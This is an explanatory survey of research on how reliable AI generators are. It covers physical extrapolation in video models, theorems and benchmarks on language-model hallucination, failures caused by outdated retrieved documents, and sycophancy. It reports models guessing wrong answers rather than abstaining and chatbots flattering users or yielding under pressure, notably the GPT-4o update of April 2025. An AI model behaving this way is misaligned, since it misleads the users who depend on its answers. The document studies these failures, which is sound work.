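A physics program drew coloured balls on a plain background. Each video showed one ball moving at a constant speed, two balls colliding, or one ball moving sideways as it fell. In the training videos, all the balls had speeds between 1 and 4 units and radii between 0.7 and 1.5. The researchers trained models from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million videos of each kind. They then gave each model the first three frames of a new video, which are enough to work out the speed, and had it generate the rest. The error is the average difference between the balls' speeds in the generated video and the correct speeds.

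To test models on new combinations, they used scenes in which a red ball and four other objects, such as jars and bars, fall and hit each other. Choosing four objects from eight kinds gives 70 combinations. They trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of these, with 100,000 videos of each, and kept ten for testing. Ten people judged whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

The table shows the main results. The speed errors are for the balls moving at constant speed.

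| Test | Less training data | More training data |
|---|---|---|
| New speeds and sizes within the training range | Error of 0.022 (22.5 million parameters, 30,000 videos) | Error of 0.012 (310 million parameters, 3 million videos) |
| New combinations of familiar objects | 67% of videos abnormal (6 combinations) | 10% abnormal (60 combinations) |
| Speeds or sizes outside the training range | Error of 0.433 (89.5 million parameters, 30,000 videos) | Error of 0.358 (the same model size, 3 million videos) |

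Within the training range, the best model was almost perfect. Its error was close to 0.010, the error that comes from measuring speeds even in a correct video. Results on new combinations improved greatly, though people still rejected 10% of those videos, compared with 2% for familiar combinations. A smaller model trained on the same 60 combinations had 24% of its videos of new combinations rejected, so model size mattered too.

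Outside the range, neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced the error. The mid-sized model's error was lowest with 300,000 videos, at 0.328. The 310-million-parameter model had an error of 0.427 after 3 million videos, about 36 times its error within the range. An error of 0.427 is less than a tenth of the speed of the fastest test balls, but more than half the speed of the slowest. The errors outside the range rose and fell unpredictably as the researchers added videos, but three amounts of data are too few to show that there is a limit below which more data cannot reduce the error.

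### Copying the nearest case

Kang and colleagues infer that the models imitate the most similar training video instead of applying a rule. In one test, they trained a model only on fast balls moving to the right and then showed it slow ones. The generated balls tended to move too fast. When they added mirror images of the training videos, a slow ball moving to the right sometimes reversed direction, apparently because the model had matched it to a mirrored video.

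They also looked at which features determine what counts as similar. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then started it with either a red square or a blue ball. In all 1,400 tests, it turned the red square into a ball or the blue ball into a square. Colour had the most influence, followed by size, speed and shape. A likely reason is that changing an object's colour alters nearly all of its pixels, while turning a square into a ball alters only the corners. When the researchers replaced the square with a ring, so that changing its shape also altered many pixels, the model no longer always kept the colour and changed the shape.

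The models could also fill gaps in their training data, so "copying" is a little too strong. When the gap between training speeds was narrow, they usually got the missing speeds right. When the training speeds were only near 1 and near 4, a ball of medium speed drifted towards one of these extremes. Putting back some of the missing speeds helped, even though the total number of videos stayed the same. For collisions, the models handled new pairs of speeds well as long as the training pairs surrounded them. Hutter's memorising learner would have failed on all of these new cases. The models are better described as blending nearby cases and falling back on the nearest one when the distance is too great.

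The project page for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* concludes that video generation fails to learn physical laws "even with scaling". The experiment supports only the paper's more careful claim that scaling alone is not enough, because the largest model had 456 million parameters and the models in the speed tests were trained only on a few balls moving within a narrow range of speeds.

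### Do large generators extrapolate?

Kang and colleagues tested one larger, pretrained generator, Stable Video Diffusion. After further training on the moving balls, its error was 0.051 within the range and 0.908 outside it. Both errors are larger than those of the 89.5-million-parameter model trained from scratch. The researchers attribute this to the difference between internet videos and their plain scenes. That difference also makes this a poor test of what a large generator has learned about ordinary motion.

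An experiment from November 2026 reached a different result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six large generators to show a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They left the original weights unchanged and trained small additions on 5,206 simulated videos. Nothing in the training stated a law of physics. For a pendulum of length L that swings out to an angle θ (in radians), the time for a full swing is approximately

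T = 2π√(L/g) · (1 + θ²/16)

where g is the strength of gravity. The training lamps had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, and the researchers tested lengths down to 0.70 and up to 1.76. Three generators (Wan, Hunyuan and Helios) always gave these lamps a swing that matched a length outside the training range, on the correct side. A fourth did so in at least 33 of 36 cases. Wan's typical error in length was at most 6.3%, although the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away, so it wasn't copying the nearest lamp.

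The θ² term was a harder test. It makes a pendulum swing 7.1% more slowly at 60° than at 10°, but it accounted for less than 1% of the motion in the training videos. Five of the six generators reproduced it after seeing two seconds of a swing.

The researchers also trained two smaller models without a pretrained generator. On videos like the training ones, these had about half of Wan's error, but they were much worse at extrapolating. When shown three lamps, the smaller models merged them into one. Their poor extrapolation agrees with Kang and colleagues' result for models trained from scratch, but Wan's better extrapolation suggests that the result doesn't carry over directly to large generators.

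It is less clear that the large generators had learned a rule. Their original training data probably included many swinging objects, so a lamp outside the range of the extra training may still have been within the range of the original data. None of them produced a normal swing before the extra training, but that training may only have linked those earlier examples to these scenes. The extrapolation was also modest. Since T depends on the square root of L, the periods of the longest and shortest lamps were only about 7% or 8% outside the training range, whereas Kang and colleagues' fastest test balls were 50% faster than any in training.

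The generators also failed in ways that a person who knew the rule would not. Given a single picture of a lamp held out at 60°, two of them left it there in midair every time. In another test, Wan learned to show a block rocking on the floor, but the block lost only 31% of the rotational speed it should have lost on impact. Impacts are brief, so they may contribute too little to the training signal.

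### Gravity on the Moon

Users may also want to choose the physical conditions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysResponse*, gave ten generators a picture of household objects and a prompt stating the gravity, friction or starting speed. They then ran a physics simulator with many values to find the one that best matched the generated motion. When the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², an object in a video by MiniMax-H3 fell as if gravity were 11.8 m/s², which is closer to the Earth's 9.8. Across the ten generators, the gravity in the videos had almost no correlation with the gravity in the prompts.

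The table gives the typical errors. The last two columns show a five-billion-parameter version of Wan before and after training on simulated videos with known conditions.

| Condition | Correct videos, same method | Best of the ten generators | Wan before training | Wan after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 3.6% | 73.5% | 94.9% | 69.1% |
| Friction | 1.4% | 68.7% | 130.3% | 70.6% |
| Starting speed | 1.1% | 53.5% | 85.8% | 45.6% |

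The generators may have learned something about gravity despite these errors. Nearly all videos are filmed on Earth, so a generator may default to Earth's gravity, much as image generators default to clocks at 10:10. In the lamp experiment, the generators also used the lamp's length in the picture instead of a conflicting number. A still picture doesn't show the strength of gravity, so a generator that doesn't use the number given for gravity has no other information about it.

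The extra training reduced all three errors and also helped with four kinds of interaction that it didn't include. On those, the error in starting speed fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%, depending on the style of the training prompts. But they involved the same objects and the same ranges of gravity, friction and speed as the training examples. Kang and colleagues' test of new combinations had already found improvement in this kind of generalisation. The result doesn't show that the model would be accurate under stronger gravity than any in its training.

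### Scores on real experiments

The best-known test with real recordings is Physics-IQ, which Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*. They filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. A generator receives the start of a video and must continue it for five seconds. A program then compares the generated video with the real recording by where, when and how much motion occurs. No experiment repeats exactly, so they filmed each one twice and defined a score of 100 as the agreement between the two takes.

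The best of eight models scored 29.5 in January 2025, and OpenAI's Sora scored 10.0 although its videos looked the most realistic. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) gives 62.6 as the highest score reported by June 2026. That is a large gain, but the score measures overlap with a recording, so it can't be converted into a share of correct videos or into nines.

Rädsch and colleagues also found that 69 of the test's 198 prompts were unclear or wrong, and that 59 recordings contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected these faults, changed the scoring and tested six generators. xAI's Grok Imagine Video came first with 34.8 points. The corrections changed the ranking considerably, so small differences between published scores mean little.

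A low score can reflect problems other than bad physics, such as unwanted camera movement. Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025, but only 13.5 in December and 12.7 the following April, with the original prompts and scoring. The cause of the drop is unknown. Better prompts doubled the April score to 25.3, largely because they stopped the camera from moving.

In other benchmarks, people or AI models judge whether a video looks physically plausible. *VideoPhy-2* (2025), which focuses on actions, reports that generated videos fall far short of physical common sense. *Towards World Simulator* (Meng et al., 2025) found that larger models and better prompts were not enough to close the gap on its own benchmark. Both benchmarks first appeared in late 2024 or early 2025, before many of the current generators.

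The most optimistic claims concern Google's Veo 3. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) argues that it can solve many visual tasks without being trained for them, as language models do with text, and compares it with Veo 2 to show how fast such models improve. The tests treated Veo and the language model that rewrites its prompts as one system, so the language model probably solved some of the tasks. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says that Veo 3's videos of a basketball bouncing down stairs respect gravity and conserve momentum. A viewer can't check either by eye, and a convincing bounce could come from training on many videos of basketballs.

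Another difficulty is that an apple may fall in a video just because the text prompt mentioned the fall, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out. Results from Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that this matters. They tested generators on pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome, such as a book that tips a can onto a shelf only if it moves fast enough. The best generator got both scenes right in 42% of the pairs that could be judged when the prompts described the outcome, but no generator got more than 12% when the prompts left it out. Veo 3 was not among the ten generators tested, so these figures don't establish how well it would do.

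### When covering the cases is enough

If developers know the range of situations in advance, they can often cover it without teaching the model a rule. The training videos have to reach the extreme speeds and leave no wide gaps, but they don't have to include every speed. Extending the range should also fix errors just outside the old limits, although new errors may then appear beyond the new limits.

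Surrounding every case with training examples becomes harder as the number of conditions grows. For two speeds, developers need all four combinations of the lowest and highest values to surround every pair in between. With 20 independent conditions, such as weights, angles and surfaces, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If each condition is within its training range 99% of the time, all 20 are within range only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Kang and colleagues therefore recommend adding more varied combinations rather than just more videos.

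For films and advertisements, good coverage may be all users need. Most scenes show familiar things moving at familiar speeds, viewers rarely notice small timing errors, and an editor can discard bad clips. *Synthetic Video Enhances Physical Fidelity in Video Synthesis* (2025) reports that carefully chosen simulated videos greatly reduced distorted human movement, even though the model still hadn't learned the underlying physics.

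Errors in motion matter more to someone who trains a robot on generated video, because the robot may learn to grip with the wrong force from a video that looks perfect. Judging generators by how their videos look can even favor one that gets the motion wrong. *PhysRVG* (2026) shows a generator trained with physics-based rewards handling new collisions and pendulums. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' scenes, the same generator moved objects only about 1% as far as it should have. Its frames still matched the correct ones more closely than any other generator's did, though a video that only repeated the first frame matched them better.

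A robot developer can reduce this risk by measuring the motion and staying within the tested range. For conditions outside that range, such as an unusually heavy load, a conventional physics simulator is safer because it calculates the motion from equations. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests using the simulator to determine the motion and the generator to make it look real.

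## Invented facts and references

A model that has learned how pendulums swing can work out the motion of a hanging lamp it has never seen, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday, because no rule connects people with dates. If the birthday wasn't in its training text and it answers anyway, it has to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

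### Why a base model invents facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a base model, which is a language model before any post-training, invents arbitrary facts at a certain minimum rate even if its training text contains no errors. This rate is close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in that text.

Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. The Good–Turing estimate then implies that about 20% of the birthday mentions in new text of the same kind will concern birthdays the model has never seen. A base model learns to reproduce the proportions of its training text, so about 20% of the birthdays it states will also be ones it hasn't seen. For each person, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so nearly all of these statements are false.

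The number of birthdays mentioned once in the training data only indicates how many others are missing from it. A model with a perfect memory would correctly recall the birthdays mentioned once.

The proof requires the model to be calibrated, which means that its probabilities match real frequencies. A calibrated weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is right to do so if it rains on 30% of those days. Kalai and Vempala's model wrote without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and N the number of training examples, then with 99% probability

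error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model gives answers to which it assigns a probability above 1/E and how often those answers occur in real text. If these frequencies differ, scaling the probabilities of those answers up or down would improve the model's predictions, so ordinary training pushes δ towards zero.

With s = 20%, E = 364, 100 million training examples and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can keep it to about 20.1%, so the bound is nearly exact. The 2023 version of the bound gave no lower limit for this example, because it subtracted 300/364, or 82%, where the new one subtracts 2/364.

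The theorem doesn't explain invented references. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear in several places, such as reference lists, indexes and their authors' web pages, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest that the models may have lacked the capacity to store so many titles. This agrees with Queen and Zou's finding that the best models now rarely invent references.

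The theorem's notion of truth is also unusual. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a statement counts as a fact only if the source of the training text could produce it. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore "hallucinates" whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

### A proof that every model is wrong somewhere

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a broader conclusion with an argument that Georg Cantor used to compare infinite sets. They list all possible models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on down the list, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to question n instead differs from the answers of the first n models, every model is wrong on infinitely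 many questions.

This proof doesn't show how often a model errs on questions that people ask. Its "correct" answers are defined solely to contradict the models, and infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of all answers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) distinguishes between inevitable and frequent errors in its title.

Xu and colleagues also give more concrete examples, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 30 there are over a billion strings, so any model whose computing time grows too slowly with the length of the question will fail when n is large enough. An ordinary program would need just as many steps to list them.

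### Saying "I don't know"

Neither theorem sets a minimum error rate for a system that can decline to answer or look things up. In the birthday example, a model that outputs "I don't know" for the 20% of birthdays missing from its training text is no longer calibrated to that text. Its δ is about 20%, which reduces the lower bound to zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know."

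Xu and colleagues say their theorem doesn't apply when a search engine or database gives a model information that wasn't in its training examples. They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But if a model answers any question its training examples didn't cover, they can define a set of correct answers that makes it wrong.

Post-training could therefore teach a model to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing someone's birthday, with a one in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than declining to answer.

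They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The table shows the result for a model that is 60% sure. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

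| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

Whether a newer model scores higher than an older one can depend on the penalty for wrong answers. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 invented answers to 33% of questions on PersonQA, its test of facts about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also answered more questions correctly, 59% against 47%. If both figures are shares of all questions, o3 attempted 92% of them and o1 only 63%, and the additional attempts added 12 percentage points of right answers and 17 of wrong ones. With no penalty, o3 scores 59 and o1 scores 47, but if each wrong answer loses a point, o3 scores 26 and o1 scores 31.

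### What the current scores count

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual recall from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test penalizes wrong answers by subtracting their percentage from the percentage of right ones. When it came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By the start of November 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed a top score of 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

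Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully right, including refusals. The lowest rate was 17% in April 2026 and 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, in November.

A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly every question. In September, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed the lowest rate on the older questions, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Such a small model can't store many facts, so it presumably declined most of the questions.

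The published figures for two leading models in November are enough to work out the rest of this table, apart from rounding.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 7% | 24% |
| Wrong, as a share of responses not fully right (the "hallucination rate") | 11% | 69% |

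Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than any other model tested, but when it didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. It gave wrong answers to 22% of all questions, 24% of the questions it answered, and 69% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. It is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one, which corresponds to a threshold t of about 35%.

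Some of the incentives have changed since Kalai and colleagues examined them. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, reports that accuracy on AA-Omniscience now counts for 10% of the firm's overall ranking of models and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. Under these weights, a model that gets two thirds of the questions right and seldom guesses benefits from guessing only if it is at least a little over 60% confident in its answer.

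*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026), a benchmark of 950 difficult questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, counts errors differently. Each question started a conversation, in which another model then asked two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested model had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automatic judge looked the source up. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. The hallucination rate is the share of hallucinations among the claims the judge could check.

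Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a rate of 38.2% with search, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Both models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Other tests of models from the same period gave much lower rates. Fan and colleagues note that, even without web search, OpenAI's GPT-5 models made errors in only about 1% of claims on LongFact, which covers well-documented topics. HalluHard's rates are higher because it asks about obscure material, uses longer conversations, and requires a supporting source for each claim. A true statement with the wrong source therefore counts as a hallucination on HalluHard but might pass on LongFact.

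Even if only 1% of claims are wrong, many answers can contain an error. The replies that Fan and colleagues checked by hand contained about 12 claims each, so at that rate about 11% of such replies would contain at least one error, if errors are independent.

The judge is also imperfect. It agreed with human checkers on 97% of decisions about whether a reference was correct, but on only 88% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. Two human checkers agreed with each other on 92.5% of decisions about support. The judge is accurate enough to show that 30% is a high rate, but not to tell 1% from 3%.

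### Facts that a model has seen but can't recall

Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns facts that the training text leaves out, but models also fail on facts that it probably contains. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked who wrote them. The models couldn't search the web or decline to answer. The researchers used citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training data, after checking that more-cited papers appear more often in two large public text collections.

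The error rate is the number of invented and missing names as a share of all the names in either the true list or the model's list. For papers with at most two citations, it was above 98% for all three models. For the most-cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Each doubling of a paper's citations was associated with about 35% lower odds of an error. At that rate, cutting the odds tenfold takes about 40 times as many citations. Most papers are far from having that many, since 79% of the 1.92 million papers in the full collection had fewer than 33.

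GPT-4o did much better when it only had to recognise the authors. Given four possible author lists, it chose the right one about 84% of the time, even for the least-cited papers. Some of this could be educated guessing, for example from names common in a field. It did worse when the wrong lists contained a real collaborator of the first author, but still much better than chance. The model had apparently stored information about many of these papers that it couldn't use to produce the names.

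This leaves room to reduce errors before reaching the theoretical minimum. A model that can recognise a right answer could generate several answers and check them. But if the author is obscure, the model may never generate the right name, as with the reversed facts.

Models can also recall the necessary facts and still choose the wrong answer. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, if a description fits both Einstein and Enrico Fermi but says the physicist did not formulate special relativity, the answer is Fermi. A model may still choose Einstein because his name appears so often next to the theory in its training data. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations. In many of the failures, the model answered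 correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately, so adding more facts to the training data wouldn't fix those errors.

### One false claim leads to another

Long answers create a further problem because the model continues from what it has already written. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how the share of unsupported claims changes from the start to the end of an answer. The study covered eleven downloadable models from three families, with up to 32 billion parameters. The table shows four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on LongFact++, a test of long factual answers. The end rates are calculated from the start rates and the relative increases.

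| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative increase | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 14% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 87% | 49% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 153% | 28% |

The table doesn't support Chakrabarti's broad conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. The largest model makes the fewest errors at both the start and the end of the answer, and its relative increase is large partly because it starts from a low rate. On the study's two other tests, however, the 32-billion model ended with a higher error rate than the 14-billion one, and slightly fewer of its claims were supported overall.

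False claims also tend to follow each other. In the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, a claim was unsupported 29% of the time after a supported claim, but about 50% of the time after an unsupported one. In the smallest model, the figures were 74% and 80%. Some of this could be because a topic has several obscure facts in a row. Chakrabarti tried to account for that by looking only at answers that contained both kinds of claim, and the effect remained.

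An experiment gives better evidence that the errors are linked. While a model was writing, Chakrabarti compared its probabilities for the next token with those of a stronger model and, where the two disagreed sharply, made the tokens with the most unusual disagreement less likely. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Intervening only between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the false claims that would have followed. However, the method needs a stronger model running alongside, which developers of the strongest model don't have.

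The later errors are also harder to detect. One common detector, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Its warning signal was about 30% weaker for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a series, and these later claims were nearly four times as numerous. Once a model has falsely written that someone studied at Harvard, its further samples may all name the same Harvard supervisor. A developer who relies on this detector will mainly find the first error in each series. Correcting that error early may prevent some of the others.

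### When the retrieved document is out of date

Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's error rate on HalluHard, a gain of 0.3 nines of reliability. Fan and colleagues found that even with search, models often cited real sources for claims those sources didn't contain. Search can also make a model wrong when it would otherwise have been right.

For *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed in medicine, law, software or the rules of online platforms. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overturned the four-decade-old *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to defer to federal agencies. The researchers first asked models about these cases without documents. When a model answered correctly, they asked again with one genuine but outdated document.

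In a test with a neutral introduction, the document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The neutral test is better evidence of a fault because the higher rates are partly due to the models following that instruction. In a separate test, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a stronger model.

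Models need documents for recent changes, so ignoring documents isn't a solution. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 87% of questions about recent medical changes correctly without help, while all twelve models tested were nearly perfect on long-established ones. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied current documents, four downloadable models followed them 97% to 100% of the time.

The models had trouble working out whether a document still applied. The researchers showed them the same document with the question dated either before or after the guidance changed, and the date made little difference to the answers. With a prompt that also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 to 50, depending on the format.

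Someone therefore has to keep recording when each document stops applying, because changes to guidelines, laws and software will keep producing new failures. Ranking documents partly by date reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could move outdated documents to the top.

Retrieval becomes less helpful as models improve. Suppose that 95% of retrieved documents are current, and that a model given one of these answers correctly 98% of the time. The other 5% are outdated and cause the model to miss 35% of the questions it would have got right on its own, without correcting any of its errors. A model that is right 80% of the time on its own then reaches 95.7% with retrieval, but one that is right 97% of the time falls to 96.3%.

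Developers could avoid some of this harm by having a model search only when it is unlikely to answer correctly without searching. Zhong and colleagues found that, in two downloadable models, the network's internal state just before it answered accounted for about 60% of the variation in how often a paper had been cited (on a logarithmic scale). Software might use this signal to start a search for an obscure paper before the model invents its authors. The signal would be less useful when medical guidance has changed, because the old advice may appear thousands of times in the model's training data.

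## Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad advice. Unlike an invented reference, praise for a mistaken opinion usually gives the user no reason to complain. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so users who are pleased by sycophantic answers can make them more common.

### How ratings reward agreement

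In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer y a score r(y) such that

P(raters prefer y to y′) = 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to

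(starting probability of y) × exp(β · r(y))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 30% of the time. If raters choose agreement over correction in 60% of comparisons, agreeing answers score about 0.41 higher, which is ln(0.6/0.4). Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β, where β is the strength of the training. The model agrees 39% of the time with β = 1 and 76% of the time with β = 5, although the raters' mild preference is the same. If raters had chosen the correction 60% of the time, training with β = 5 would have reduced agreement to 5%.

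Real raters favour agreement, but not consistently. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers for which Anthropic had collected ratings. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. However, no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

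For each of many prompts containing a mistake, Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and decreased on the others, as the formula predicts.

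Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes contribute to this bias, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and haven't tested it.

Training on ratings isn't the only reason models agree with users. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to released ones. A claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", swayed even the base models, and a professor's claim swayed them more than an unreliable person's. Base models have had no training on ratings, so they must have learned this from ordinary text.

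Base models, however, largely kept their answers when the user objected without giving a reason, while every post-trained version dropped its answers more often than its base model did. Some of those versions had trained only on example answers, not yet on ratings, so training on ratings can't fully explain this behaviour either.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that accidentally made it more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

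The update added a reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed the handling of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The buttons also fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since the person who presses them usually wrote the prompt.

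Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with other users'. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

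The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the fault because it measured the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just begun to reward, so a more flattering model would score higher.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. So OpenAI removed the fault by withdrawing the update, and had to start the repair cycle again from the older model. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and to let problems with behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

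Users noticed this fault within days because the change was sudden and large. If sycophancy had increased a little with each of several updates, they might not have noticed it.

### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Researchers measure sycophancy in at least five ways, according to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025). Progress on one measure may not carry over to another. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed forms of sycophancy. The forms produced such similar text that a classifier identified the form correctly only 57.8% of the time, but they were perfectly separable in the network's internal states.

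The best evidence of improvement comes from tests of whether models give way under pressure. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) put 60 models from 13 companies through scripted conversations in which a user pushed for something over four messages. One user, a maths teacher, insisted that 5 × 9 is 54. Others wanted a false doctor's note or encouragement for a bad plan. Newer and more capable models gave way less often. The rank correlation between giving way and a public index of capability was −0.64 on the first three scripts and −0.69 on six later ones, where −1 would mean that a more capable model always gave way less. Because newer models are also more capable, Parikh couldn't tell whether newness or capability matters.

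Assistants have improved a lot on this measure. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged a correct answer. In Parikh's test, seven of the nine OpenAI models from 2026 held their position in every scene except one.

But a model can give way less often simply because it is surer of its answer. Yao and colleagues measure this firmness as

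gap = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

A user's suggestion can replace a model's answer only if its influence is at least as large as the gap between the two. The gap is the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities before the suggestion. If the model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the suggested one 5%, the gap is 2.9. With 99% and 0.5%, it is 5.3. A suggestion with an influence of 3 would change the first answer but not the second. Newer models may therefore keep their answers on arithmetic and still switch to the user's on questions that are hard for them.

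Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for verdicts on 240 moral situations, then had the user state the opposite opinion. A model changed its verdict about 40 percentage points more often when its own earlier answers had been divided than when they had been unanimous.

The kind of pressure mattered too. A fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without pressure, but a mild challenge that stated no opinion added only 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to the challenge than to the opinion. Across the models, the ranking by sensitivity to the opinion was almost unrelated to the ranking by sensitivity to the challenge, so a single score for "giving way" can be misleading.

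### Flattery and praise

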